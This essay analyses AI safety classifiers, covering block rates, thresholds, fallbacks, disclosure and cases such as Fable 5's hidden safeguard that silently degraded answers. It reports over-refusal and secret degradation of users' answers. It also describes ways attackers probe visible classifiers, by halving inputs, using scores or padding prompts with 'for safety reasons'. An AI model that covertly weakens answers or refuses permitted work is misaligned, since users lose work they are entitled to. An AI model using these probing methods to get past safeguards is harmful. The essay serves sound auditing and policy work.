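If Claude itself declines a request, its API returns an ordinary answer without the "refusal" stop reason. The category is null when a block fits none of the named policy areas, so software that checks only the category will miss some blocks. The API also returns a record of every attempt, including the model used and its number of output tokens. Zero output tokens suggest the input classifier acted, and a positive count means the block came partway through the answer. If the customer asked for the whole answer at once and a fallback model replies, the API discards the first model's partial text, and this record is the only trace of it.

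OpenAI's signals are harder to interpret, partly because one error code covers both blocked requests and suspended access. When Codex reroutes a request to a weaker model, the response's model field shows the change, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a developer's guide. Wintermute and colleagues recognised OpenAI's blocks by a phrase in the error text. This method fails if the wording changes, and OpenAI notes that some models and app versions still show older messages.

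Google's two interfaces give different amounts of detail about what was blocked. In the Gemini API, the codes "jailbreak", "prohibited_content" and "blocklist" all mean that a filter blocked the request. Google's *Safety settings* explains that the code "safety" can refer to either the request or the response. Google's cloud platform has separate fields for prompts and responses, and *Safety and content filters* describes a restricted setting that returns the filters' scores without blocking anything. The adjustable filters are off by default on recent Gemini models, so if a customer has never changed the settings, the model or the built-in protections are the more likely source of a mistake.

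Azure reports its verdicts on the prompt and the answer separately. Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* shows that, for some filters, the results also distinguish "detected" from "filtered", so a customer can have a filter report what it detects without blocking the text. An agent's own filter settings completely override those of the underlying model, so someone trying to explain a block can easily inspect the wrong settings.

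When a service gives no usable field, outsiders can still make a good guess. Zhang and colleagues cite work that used status codes, response times and writing style to distinguish blocks from model refusals. The method scored 0.98 on F1, a measure combining precision and recall, with a maximum of 1.

### Text the user never typed

Instructions written by an app's developer can trigger a block, just as a file or a web page can. Claude's classifiers, for example, block requests for the model to reproduce its internal reasoning. Anthropic warns that the wording that triggers the block may be in a system prompt, a tool description or a skill (a reusable set of instructions), which the app's developer usually writes. If a company uses its system prompt to tell Claude to fill in a "reasoning" section before answering, its customers may get refusals on ordinary questions.

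*False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, a post on a Microsoft forum, describes a similar case. A developer wrote a French instruction telling a chatbot to ask new users whether they preferred the formal or informal word for "you". Azure's filter blocked it as "Sexual (medium)". According to the error message, the response had triggered the filter, although the developer's example was an instruction to the assistant. This is one person's account, but an end user of that chatbot could not have worked out what went wrong.

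To find the cause, an auditor can resend a blocked request several times, each time leaving out one part, such as the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the attached files or the earlier conversation. If the request goes through without the system prompt, rewording the user's question won't help. The block may depend on two parts together, so the auditor should also test each part alone.

### Fallbacks that leave no refusal

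After a block, later requests in the same conversation can stay with the fallback model, both in Claude's apps and in the API, where this lasts about an hour. This saves the customer from paying for attempts that would probably fail again. But the API records no new refusal for those later requests, because no model has declined them.

Suppose a company handles 1,000 conversations of 20 requests each, and a classifier blocks the fifth request in 50 of them. The log shows 50 refusals in 20,000 requests, or 0.25%. If the blocked request and every later one in the same conversation go to the weaker model, that model answers 16 requests in each of the 50 conversations. The total is 800 requests, which is 4% of all requests and 16 times the number of logged refusals.

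The later requests do leave other traces. The weaker model's name appears in the response, and the record of attempts has an entry for the fallback but none for the model the customer asked for. Anthropic advises customers to log refusals and fallback answers as separate events.

Counting only fallbacks would also miss some flagged requests. If the fallback model is overloaded, the API skips it and returns the refusal, so users can see more refusals on a busy day even though the classifier hasn't changed. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, some requests flagged on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 in Claude's apps have no fallback.

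OpenAI's account-level measures can have an even wider effect. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* reports that repeated flags can send all of an account's requests to the weaker model, including ones no classifier would flag. OpenAI has said it plans to replace most of these account-level checks with checks on single requests.

### An audit, layer by layer

The developer can see every layer, not just the final response, so it should log each layer's verdict on each request, including the verdicts that let a request through. It should also log the score, the threshold, the classifier's version and the model that answered.

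Live logs are biased because a request that the input classifier blocks never reaches the later layers. To remove this bias, the developer can send every request to the model and the output classifier, whatever the input classifier decided, and withhold the results of blocked requests from users.

In an invented example, reviewers have judged 100,000 requests harmless, and the developer has recorded which layers would stop each one:

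| Layers that would stop the request | Harmless requests |
|---|---|
| Input classifier only | 120 |
| Model only | 150 |
| Output classifier only | 40 |
| Input classifier and model | 100 |
| Input classifier and output classifier | 80 |
| Total | 490 |

The live log would attribute 300 of the 490 mistakes to the input classifier, because it acts first. But switching it off would help only 120 users, since the model or the output classifier would still stop the other 180. The model alone causes 150 mistakes, more than the 120 caused by the input classifier alone, though the live log would attribute only half as many mistakes to the model as to the input classifier. To help the 100 people whom both the input classifier and the model would stop, the developer has to fix both.

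No row combines the model and the output classifier because, when the model declines, the output classifier has only a refusal to check. The results therefore don't show whether it would have cut off a real answer. To find out, the developer has to test the requests on a version of the model without refusal training. The output classifier might then cut off answers to some of the 150 requests that only the model stops.

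The developer can use the stored verdicts to work out the effect of removing a classifier layer, but it needs a fresh run whenever one layer changes what the next one reads, as response steering does by adding instructions to the prompt. Model refusals also vary from run to run, so Wintermute and colleagues ran every task three times. A request that the model declines once in three attempts shouldn't go into the table as a firm refusal.

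The developer should repeat the exercise on harmful requests in a closed test. Suppose that, of 1,000 harmful requests, 2 are caught only by the input classifier and 60 only by the output classifier. Loosening the input classifier would then unblock at most 120 harmless users and let through at most 2 more attacks per 1,000, while loosening the output classifier would unblock at most 40 and let through up to 60. Outsiders can't check that choice from a single refusal rate, but they could if the developer published the unique and shared blocks for both kinds of request.

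## Whether fewer false positives must mean more misses

A developer can cut false positives by raising the score at which its classifier blocks a request, but the classifier will then miss more harmful requests. The developer can also train a classifier that better distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, which can reduce both errors. Users see fewer blocks either way. Anthropic reported large cuts in Fable's blocks in August, September and November 2026, and published much better evidence about misses for some of these changes than for others.

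### Moving the threshold and improving the classifier

The classifier gives harmful requests higher scores than harmless ones on average, but the two ranges overlap. Wherever the developer puts the threshold, some harmless requests will score above it and some harmful ones below it. Raising the threshold lets through more harmless requests, but also more harmful ones.

Better training moves the scores of harmful and harmless requests further apart. In an invented example, each group's scores follow a bell curve. The old classifier scores the average harmful request 3 standard deviations above the average harmless one, and a better classifier widens the gap to 3.8.

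| Classifier and threshold | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Old classifier, low threshold | 6.7% | 93% |
| Old classifier, higher threshold | 1.0% | 75% |
| Better classifier, set to block 1% of harmless requests | 1.0% | 93% |
| Better classifier, set to block 6.7% of harmless requests | 6.7% | 99% |

Raising the old classifier's threshold cuts false positives by 85% but lowers recall from 93% to 75%. Switching to the better classifier cuts false positives by the same amount and keeps recall at 93%. Users whose questions now get answers can't tell which change the developer made. If the developer instead uses the better classifier only to reduce misses, users won't notice the improvement, because false positives don't fall.

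Loosening the policy can also lower both error rates without making the classifier any better at telling attackers from defenders, because newly allowed requests no longer count as misses.

### Where to put the threshold

A developer can turn the earlier comparison of errors into a threshold for p, the probability that a request is harmful. Let C_fp be the cost of a false positive and C_miss the damage from a miss that a block would actually have prevented. Blocking is cheaper when

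p > C_fp ÷ (C_fp + C_miss)

If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false positive, the developer should block any request with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful. About 999 in 1,000 requests just above that threshold are harmless. A wide safety margin is therefore reasonable for anyone who accepts that weighting.

A classifier's score is usually not the p in this rule. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, and it gives a request a 90% chance of being harmful, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 1 in 10,000 real requests is harmful, the odds in production are about 9 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.09%. If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false positive, the threshold for blocking is 0.1%, so the developer should let the request through.

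The rule also implies that the better the fallback, the more harmless requests a developer can justify blocking. If a blocked user gets a good answer from another model, C_fp is only the difference in value between the two answers. A fallback that cuts C_fp to a tenth lowers the threshold from 0.1% to about 0.01%.

The weak point is the estimate of how much worse a miss is than a false positive, because nobody knows the harm from a miss to within a factor of ten. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the classifier should block requests with more than a 1% chance of being harmful, and if it is 9,999 times as bad, that threshold falls to 0.01%. Two careful people could disagree by that much about an engineered virus and never find evidence to settle it.

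### Who sets the costs and who bears them

The developer implicitly weighs false positives against misses when it chooses the threshold. Anthropic says it can adjust the size of its safety margin, but it hasn't published how much weight it gives each error.

False positives mostly harm users, who get weaker answers, lose time and are sometimes charged for the blocked request. Most of the people a successful attack would hurt may never have used the model. Neither group has a direct say in where the threshold is set.

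False positives do some harm to the developer too. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its safeguards (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Blocking also lowers Anthropic's benchmark scores. In OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 scored zero on any task where the safeguards intervened, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. These harms give the company a reason to reduce blocking, but they depend on how many customers complain or leave, so a small group such as virologists may not have much effect.

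In cybersecurity, a false positive can itself lead to an attack. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that the same tools help both defenders and attackers. If one in every 1,000 wrongly blocked defenders suffers a breach as bad as the attack that a miss would allow, the harm from a false positive (C_fp) is at least a thousandth of the harm from a miss (C_miss). The threshold for blocking should then be at least about 0.1%, however severe the attack. This limit is weaker in biology, where delaying an experiment rarely exposes anyone to an immediate attack, although slowing vaccine research also does harm.

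Governments can change the developer's costs too, as Anthropic found within days of releasing Fable 5.

### The June suspension and the July classifier

Two days after Fable 5's launch, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials to share its report of a way around the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the release several times and the government had not objected.

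Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in calls with senior officials that the bypass was narrow, but the Commerce Department imposed export controls on 12 June. A source familiar with the company told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic had 90 minutes to pull the model. Anthropic suspended both Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic said the new classifier blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases" (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). The company didn't say how much more often the classifier flags harmless coding and debugging.

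In this case, retraining reduced misses but increased false positives. The behaviour the engineers were trying to catch closely resembles ordinary defensive work, so catching nearly all of it meant blocking more of that work too. Training a new classifier therefore doesn't guarantee the improvement in the third row of the table above.

The extra blocks probably prevented little harm. In one case, Fable had written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tried eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration.

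Missing this technique therefore did the public little harm, but it led to Anthropic losing its two most capable models for almost three weeks. A developer that expects this kind of response will set its threshold according to what might alarm a government, which can be much lower than the danger justifies.

### The August biology update

When Anthropic rewrote its biology rules in August, it described harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then retrained the classifier on new data. In testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

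An unconfirmed breakdown gives reductions of 67% on Claude.ai, 55% on Cowork, 17% on Claude Code and 7% on the developer platform. All four are below 85%, so that figure can't be their average. They would make sense as reductions in all fallbacks, since biology probably accounts for few of the blocks on a coding product.

Anthropic has also described the 85% figure inconsistently. In August it applied the figure to all biology-related fallbacks, but in September it applied it only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the September description is right, total biology-related fallbacks may have fallen by much less than 85%. They may not have fallen at all for professional biologists, whose dual-use work the classifier still barred, as Constantin (2026) noted at the time in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

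Anthropic's August announcement gives no recall for either the old or the new classifier. Anthropic says only that it verified the new one "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. "Generally" could mean 99% or 85%, and it doesn't show whether recall rose or fell.

The drop in fallbacks can't show whether the new classifier misses more harmful requests. Suppose the launch classifier produced 10,000 biology fallbacks, 10 of them on harmful requests, and the new one produces 1,500 on the same traffic. Fallbacks drop by 85% whether the 1,500 include all 10 harmful requests or only 5. In the second case, the new classifier lets through half of the harmful requests that the old one caught.

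Even so, most of the improvement is probably real. The launch classifier blocked almost all biology, including questions about photosynthesis and blood tests that carry almost no risk. A classifier can learn to allow those questions without also allowing dangerous ones. Better training had already cut the share of traffic that an early Anthropic prototype refused from 44% to under 2%, with the same rules. If the new classifier still catches everything the August rules prohibit, and the 85% refers to all biology fallbacks, then at most 15% of the launch blocks were on prohibited material.

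Further cuts in false positives will probably be harder, because the remaining blocks are concentrated in areas such as toxicology and molecular design, where legitimate and dangerous requests have much more in common. The 85% cut came from allowing schoolwork, so it doesn't show that Anthropic could make a similar cut for drug designers.

The update may have raised the threshold as well as improved the classifier. Anthropic's diagram shows the classifier's boundary moving towards the harmful end, as it would with a higher threshold, while the caption describes a classifier that is better at discerning subtle differences.

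If a classifier is changed to block fewer legitimate requests, it would most likely miss more harmful requests that are disguised. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, and each new exemption gives them something to imitate. The new classifier could catch as many plainly worded harmful requests as the old one and still miss more disguised ones.

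### Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2

Anthropic said its cybersecurity safeguards produced 60% fewer false positives with Fable 5.1, released on 1 September. In the same announcement, it said Claude Code users would see about 60% fewer interventions per session, a count that includes correct blocks. Anthropic attributes part of the fall to a rule change that lets the model search for software vulnerabilities.

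The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline. Anthropic compares the interventions with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which probably means the stricter ones it introduced in July. If the July classifier had raised blocks from 100 to 150, a 60% cut would bring them to 60, which is only 40% below the launch level. But Anthropic says in its system card that it expects significantly fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch, so the September change probably did more than reverse July's increase.

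The system card comes closest to showing both errors before and after a change. It compares Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 on several tests:

- **Harmful requests:** Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the top of the scale on a test covering prohibited and high-risk dual-use work.
- **Defensive coding:** Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer harmless sessions than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5. Anthropic took the sessions from traffic to two older Opus models, so Fable's own blocks hadn't shaped the sample.
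- **Repeated attacks:** An automated attacker made up to 400 calls in each session, learned which ones the safeguards blocked, and could go back and try another approach. Fable 5.1 resisted it about as well as Fable 5 did.

The last test covers attackers who reword a blocked request and try again, which the threshold rule leaves out because it treats each request separately. Anthropic had added and removed tasks since its previous report, so it reran the older models on the revised set, which keeps the comparison fair.

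Together these results are decent evidence that Anthropic reduced false positives in cybersecurity without a large increase in misses, but they can't rule out a small increase. When a classifier catches every example in a test, the test can't show whether it would miss harder ones. Even if the classifier missed none of 300 harmful examples, its true miss rate on similar requests could be as high as 1%.

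It is also hard to say how much of the improvement came from better training. Anthropic credits the revised policy with helping to reduce blocks on secure coding and patching, even though both were harmless under the old rules as well as the new ones. When the classifier no longer has to stop searches for flaws in source code, it can also block fewer requests to fix them.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that the next release, Fable 5.2, had 55% fewer blocked requests in early tests, with safeguards that Anthropic considers no weaker than the previous model's. This drop and September's 60% can be combined into a total reduction of 82% only if both figures measure the same thing, and the September figure measures cybersecurity interventions per session.

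### Evidence from OpenAI's models

OpenAI's safeguards became stricter between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. On the BioTIER biology prompts, the refusal rate rose from 66% to 82.9% for high-risk prompts and from 1% to 4.7% for safe ones.

Under the bell-curve model from the earlier example, Sol would have refused about 86% of high-risk prompts if OpenAI had made it more cautious until it refused 4.7% of safe ones. Astra refused slightly fewer high-risk prompts, 82.9%, so the change looks more like a lower threshold for refusing than a classifier that is better at telling the prompts apart. This comparison is rough, because the refusals combine several layers and real scores may not follow bell curves.

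In *CyberDualEval*, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both refused every request for a proof of concept, but Astra refused only 1% of the requests to find and explain a flaw, while Opus 5.5 refused 49%. Different policies may explain part of that gap, but Astra's results are still good evidence that a developer can block all of the riskier requests without wrongly blocking many of the safer ones.

### Requests that no classifier can separate

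When an attacker and a defender send the same words, a classifier that reads only those words has to treat them alike, however well the developer trains it. Suppose 1 in 500 people who send a particular request is an attacker. If a missed attack is 999 times as bad as a wrongly blocked request, the developer should block all 500 people, 499 of them wrongly.

Information about the sender can improve this trade-off. If a developer vets its users and identifies a group in which only 1 in 50,000 is an attacker, it can answer everyone in that group and keep blocking everyone else. Anthropic's verification programmes for security professionals and life scientists work this way.

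A developer can also limit what users receive. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that direct access is riskiest, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. The risk is much lower if users receive only a finished product, such as a patch or a security alert. Claude Security gives business customers some of the benefit of Mythos 5.1 this way, by scanning a company's code and suggesting patches for people to review. Because an attacker gains less from a patch than from a conversation, C_miss falls and the developer can block fewer requests.

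### A test that would settle the question

To find out whether an update reduced false positives but lowered recall, a developer has to measure both error rates for the old and new classifiers on the same two sets of requests, one harmful and one harmless. It should choose both sets before retraining starts and keep them out of the training data. If the rules have also changed, it should label the requests under both versions and report both results, so that readers can tell whether the classifier improved or the policy became looser.

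The harmful set should include borderline and disguised requests, because a test that every classifier passes can't detect a decline. OpenAI already builds a hard set of this kind for its monitor, which caught 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases, so a later score could be higher or lower. The developer can publish the rates without publishing the requests. It should also repeat its automated attacks on the new classifier with the same number of attempts, because attackers will adapt to it.

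Testing both classifiers on the same requests makes small changes easier to detect. In a hypothetical test of 2,000 harmful requests, the old classifier catches 1,900 and the new one 1,880. The new one misses 50 that the old one caught and catches 30 that the old one missed. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time. If each classifier were tested on a different set of 2,000 requests, the same one-point fall in recall could easily be chance, since equally good classifiers would show a gap at least that large about 16% of the time.

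A small loss of recall wouldn't necessarily make the update a mistake. Suppose the update also cut the false positive rate from 6.7% to 1%. In a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, it would wrongly block about 57,000 fewer harmless requests and miss one more harmful one. The update is worthwhile if a miss is less than about 57,000 times as bad as a false positive. It would easily be worthwhile for a developer who considers a miss 999 times as bad, but the old classifier would be better for one who considers a miss a million times as bad.

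## How much to tell users about a block

Telling users that a request was blocked lets those who were wrongly blocked reword the question, try another model or complain. It also shows attackers which attempts failed. If attackers learn enough from this to get through more often, the developer may widen the safety margin to compensate, which blocks more harmless requests.

### Probing a visible safeguard

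An attacker who can see blocks can find a classifier's weak spots by trial and error. Suppose a single line in a 1,000-line file triggers the classifier. The attacker can find that line in about ten requests by testing half of the remaining text each time, and then reword it. thezvi calls a visible fallback an "oracle" for this reason. He quotes a user who said Fable would help with research on models' inner workings if they wrote "for safety reasons" every six words and never used the word "improve". The user was probably joking, but a real attacker would work in much the same way.

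If the safeguard gives no sign that it has acted, the attacker has to guess whether it has from the quality of the answers, which takes far longer. The developer can then apply the safeguard to a narrower set of requests and interfere with fewer harmless ones.

The argument for telling users about a block is that even a narrow safeguard catches some harmless users, who can't correct or contest an error they don't know about and may act on the bad answer. An engineer might spend a week of computing time on a training setup that the model would normally have advised against. The developer also loses the complaints that would have revealed its classifier's mistakes, so hidden errors will probably last longer.

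### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it promised in its launch post to tell users whenever a classifier sent their request to Opus 4.8. The post listed classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Anthropic disclosed another safeguard, on work towards competing AI models, only in the 319-page system card.

Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reproduces the original passage. Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but some companies would ignore that ban. The safeguard therefore targeted requests about pretraining pipelines, infrastructure for training a model across many machines, and AI chip design.

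Fable 5 would keep answering these requests, but less effectively. The card named three possible methods:

- **Prompt modification** changes the text that the model receives.
- **Steering vectors** shift the model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** trains a small set of weights to change how the model behaves, without retraining all of it.

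According to Anthropic's revised card, early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly. Anthropic tracked these failures as a possible sign of distress in the model. The version it launched did not increase the signs of distress.

In the original card, Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations (quoted in Willison, 2026). It dropped the estimate when it revised the card.

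The safeguard could have weakened much more than 0.03% of the answers the affected organisations received. The share would have been roughly 30% or more if each organisation sent an average amount of traffic, and at least about 3% if each sent ten times the average.

### The objections and the reversal

Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to protect its maker's goals. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried about the effect on medical research that depends on machine learning. Goldman quotes Neyshabur's parody, in which Fable tells someone researching Alzheimer's that it is "becoming a bit dumb" about the machine-learning part of the work.

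Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, accepted that Anthropic was entitled to openly restrict requests about biology and cybersecurity, and asked why it hadn't used a visible classifier for AI research too. Lambert also worried about the precedent, because a developer that secretly weakens answers might later have a model secretly interfere with a workplace it considered unsafe.

Anthropic announced the reversal on 10 June, the day after the launch, and revised the card on 11 June. Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and API customers would get a reason. The company had hidden the safeguard so that it could be narrower and the model could come out sooner. It warned that a visible version would wrongly block more requests until the classifiers improved.

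Anthropic kept the restriction itself. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company cited its terms of service and national security, saying it didn't want Claude to help foreign adversaries optimise their chips. Willison welcomed the visibility but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category. Lambert said the change addressed a key concern but didn't fully restore trust.

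Anthropic's reasoning is plausible, but the company didn't say how many more false positives visibility would cause. Even a large increase might have been worthwhile. thezvi argues that openly downgrading ten times as many requests would disrupt people less than secretly weakening a few, because secrecy also leads unaffected users to distrust odd answers. A visible false positive also does less harm than a hidden one, since the user knows to check the answer or look elsewhere.

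In the safeguard's defence, thezvi points out that every AI company trains its models to suppress some answers, often without users noticing. However, everyone who uses a model gets the same trained model, so anyone's tests can detect the effects. A safeguard that acts only on selected requests is much harder to detect.

The safeguard would probably also have deceived honest researchers more than the rivals it targeted. A well-funded laboratory that read about it in the card could have run the same task many times to look for it, but a graduate student who asked once would have had little chance of noticing it.

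### Why outsiders can't measure a hidden intervention

An answer weakened by a safeguard looks like any other poor answer, and models give poor answers for many reasons. Suppose Fable normally completes a task 80% of the time and the safeguard lowers that to 60%. A tester would need about 80 runs with the safeguard and 80 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need to know which tasks trigger the safeguard and have access to the same model without it.

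Testing ordinary requests wouldn't reveal the safeguard's effect. If it affects 0.03% of them and lowers the success rate on those by 20 percentage points, the average success rate falls by 0.006 percentage points, which is far too small for a normal benchmark to detect.

User reports don't provide the count either. After the launch, many people insisted online that the true rate was well above 0.03%. Some may have blamed the safeguard for the model's ordinary mistakes, and other users may have received weakened answers without realizing it.

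A visible fallback makes it much easier for outside testers to tell when safeguards have affected a model's score. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding in a command-line environment, Mythos 5 scored 88% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Anthropic reported that 20.9% of Fable's attempts had fallen back to Opus 4.8, which probably explains the gap. If the safeguards had been hidden, an outside tester would have seen only a slightly weaker model.

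### Silent model switching at OpenAI

In September 2025, OpenAI also began testing a system in ChatGPT that moved sensitive or emotional messages to a different model without telling the user. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the system switched models one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked (reproduced in Willison, 2025), but users who didn't suspect a switch had no reason to ask.

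The Decoder reports that users themselves identified one of the stricter models, "gpt-5-chat-safety". Paying subscribers complained of "silent overrides", and TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* noted that they couldn't turn off the switching. OpenAI's later explanation, which a user quotes in *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025), describes a "Used GPT-5" note under some replies. Another user complained in *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o* that switching models without disclosure stops developers and researchers from tracing why a model's behaviour changed.

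Unlike Anthropic's safeguard, this OpenAI system was meant to handle delicate conversations better, not to make the answers worse. But a researcher comparing models would have had the same problem, since some of the answers came from a model they hadn't chosen.

In February 2026, OpenAI began rerouting suspected cybersecurity work from GPT-5.3-Codex to the weaker GPT-5.2 before it had added notices to all its products. In *Ask HN* (2026), a subscriber reports that Codex suddenly slowed down and felt different one afternoon. They say they turned on detailed logs and found GPT-5.2 listed as the model. At one point, the notice existed only in a test version of Codex's command-line tool, and OpenAI promised to add it to all versions within days. *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's plan to tell users about the rerouting and how to regain access.

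The subscriber could confirm the switch because a different model's name appeared in the log. Fable 5's original safeguard changed the model's behavior without switching to another model, so the model names in a log would have looked normal.

By mid-2026, OpenAI was telling Codex users when a request needed extra safety checks and letting them choose whether to retry with a faster, less capable model. OpenAI says Codex "will not silently switch models through this control". That promise doesn't rule out silent switching outside this feature.

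### Five degrees of disclosure

A developer can reveal some facts about a block and withhold others.

| What the developer reveals | Use to an honest user | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| That a block occurred | Knows to reword, switch models or complain | Learns at once whether an attempt failed |
| Its category | Can tell that the classifier misread the subject | Learns which safeguard to work around |
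| The policy text | Can check whether the policy allows the request | Can imitate requests that the policy allows |
| The triggering passage | Can remove or explain one phrase or file | Knows exactly what to reword |
| The score | Learns how close the request was to passing | Can measure progress while still blocked |

Developers should always tell users when a request has been blocked. Otherwise, users can't use any other information about the block, and outsiders can't count mistakes. It's usually worth giving the category too. This tells an attacker asking about malware little, because they already know which classifier is likely to stop them, but someone whose cooking question triggers a biology block probably wouldn't have guessed the category.

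The policy text helps attackers disguise requests, but it describes only what the developer wants to block, and many jailbreaks exploit the classifier's failures to apply the policy. A developer can publish the policy once for everyone, without giving attackers feedback on each attempt. Users can then dispute the rule as well as its application. A very detailed policy carries more risk, because its exceptions suggest which cover stories might work.

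The hardest decision is whether to show users the passage that triggered the block. In the earlier example, showing it would save the attacker about ten requests, which is a small gain unless those requests would have got the account banned. It could save an honest user hours, especially if the passage is in a file or web page they never read closely. A developer could compromise by naming the part of the input that contains the passage, such as an attachment or the system prompt, without quoting it.

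Scores should usually stay private because they help attackers more than honest users, who gain little from learning that a request scored 0.91 instead of 0.89. Suppose an attacker has 20 possible edits and must make exactly the right five to get through. If the classifier returns only a yes or a no, they might have to try up to 15,504 combinations. If they can see scores, and each of the right edits lowers the score on its own, they can test the 20 edits separately and then combine the best five, which takes only 21 requests. The advantage is usually smaller than this because real attackers have better ways to search with a yes or a no, such as starting from an allowed request and gradually making it more harmful.

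### From a bare refusal to named categories

Anthropic has disclosed more over time. In its 2025 guide for the Claude 4 models, it told programmers that a classifier block would return only the word "refusal". Each company using the models had to write its own notice without knowing the reason for the block, so its users saw either a vague apology or a guess.

At launch, Fable 5's API returned a reason and a category for visible blocks, and the June reversal extended this to blocked work on competing models. Anthropic's current guide lists five categories: cybersecurity, biology, frontier model development, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and other harms covered by its usage policy. Most blocks also come with a short explanation, but the guide's example, that the request "could enable cyber harm", adds almost nothing to the category.

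Anthropic explains much more about blocks for reasoning extraction than about blocks for biology and cybersecurity. It lists the kinds of wording that commonly trigger a reasoning block and suggests other ways to get an explanation from the model. For biology and cybersecurity, it mainly warns that legitimate work can also trigger a block. The difference makes sense if advice on avoiding a reasoning block leads people to an acceptable alternative, while similar advice about biology might help someone disguise a dangerous request.

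OpenAI gives its API customers only an error code for cybersecurity blocks. Its notices in Codex are ambiguous, because an extra check can result from the current request or from a series of earlier ones that the system classified as risky. In the second case, OpenAI may check every request from the account for a while, including unrelated ones, so rewording the latest request may not help.

### Charging for blocked requests

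Besides limiting what attackers learn, a developer can make each attempt cost money. Anthropic gives this reason for charging for some requests blocked before any output. As of September 2026, it charges for these blocks in biology, frontier model development and reasoning extraction, where it says it measures "low volumes of false positives", but not in cybersecurity. If a block cuts off an answer, the customer pays for the input and the partial output in every category.

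Harmful requests are so rare that most of the charges could be for harmless ones, even with few false positives. Customers need the classifier's precision in each category to judge whether the charges are fair, but Anthropic doesn't publish it.

The charge also rises with the length of the request, so it may be a weak deterrent to attackers who send short ones. Interconnects gives Fable 5's launch price as $10 per million input tokens. At that price, an attacker could send 10,000 blocked probes of 500 tokens each for $50. A biology company would pay the same for 25 mistaken blocks on 200,000-token requests, a plausible length for an agent working through research papers. Discounts for text the system has recently processed could reduce the company's bill, and attackers who need very long prompts would pay more.

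When a block is charged, customers who use a fallback pay for both the block and the fallback's answer. If the notice is vague, users may have to resend a request several times to find out what triggered the classifier, and they may pay each time, which discourages them from investigating. Anthropic could reduce the burden on honest users by refunding confirmed mistakes, or by charging only after an account has had many blocks in a day. The second option would still penalise professionals whose ordinary work triggers the classifier repeatedly.

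### Measuring how much disclosure helps attackers

Developers may already have some useful evidence. Anthropic could check whether people reworded flagged requests more often after it made the June safeguard visible, and how many more false positives followed. The comparison would be rough because the classifier changed and the public had learned about the safeguard. OpenAI introduced its Codex notices in stages, so it could compare how often users with and without the notice reworded their requests. However, people who install test versions may behave differently from other users.

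Anthropic could get a clearer answer by repeating its automated attacks on Fable 5.1 with the same tasks and classifier, varying only what the attacker learns, from no notice to the full score. If attackers succeeded in 20% of sessions with a bare notice and 30% with a category, about 290 sessions of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The experiment should also include human experts, since they may make better use of a written policy than an automated attacker does.

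The developer could then express the result in false positives by adjusting the threshold for each degree of disclosure until attackers succeeded equally often, and counting the harmless requests blocked. Suppose revealing the category requires raising the false positive rate from 0.05% to 0.06%. The classifier would block 600 of every million harmless requests instead of 500, but the users who sent those 600 would all know the category. To find out whether that knowledge is worth the extra blocks, the developer could randomly vary the notice that blocked users see and measure how many of them then get a useful answer.

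## How refusing an answer differs from removing content

The European Union already regulates what social media platforms owe people whose posts they remove, and AI developers could borrow those rules for people whose requests they wrongly block. Some of the rules suit blocked requests well, but others make little sense because the person has lost an answer that may never have existed, rather than a post they made.

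### The Santa Clara Principles

Under the Santa Clara Principles of May 2018, platforms should publish numbers, notify users and allow appeals. The numbers should cover suspended accounts as well as removed posts, according to the Benton Institute's *The Santa Clara Principles on Transparency and Accountability in Content Moderation*. Platforms should also tell everyone what they prohibit and give each affected user the reason for the decision.

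The 2021 revision kept these demands and added more general principles. Under one of them, companies should make sure that their automated moderation works reliably and submit it to regular assessment, which is close to an audit. The principles are voluntary and were written for content that users had already created.

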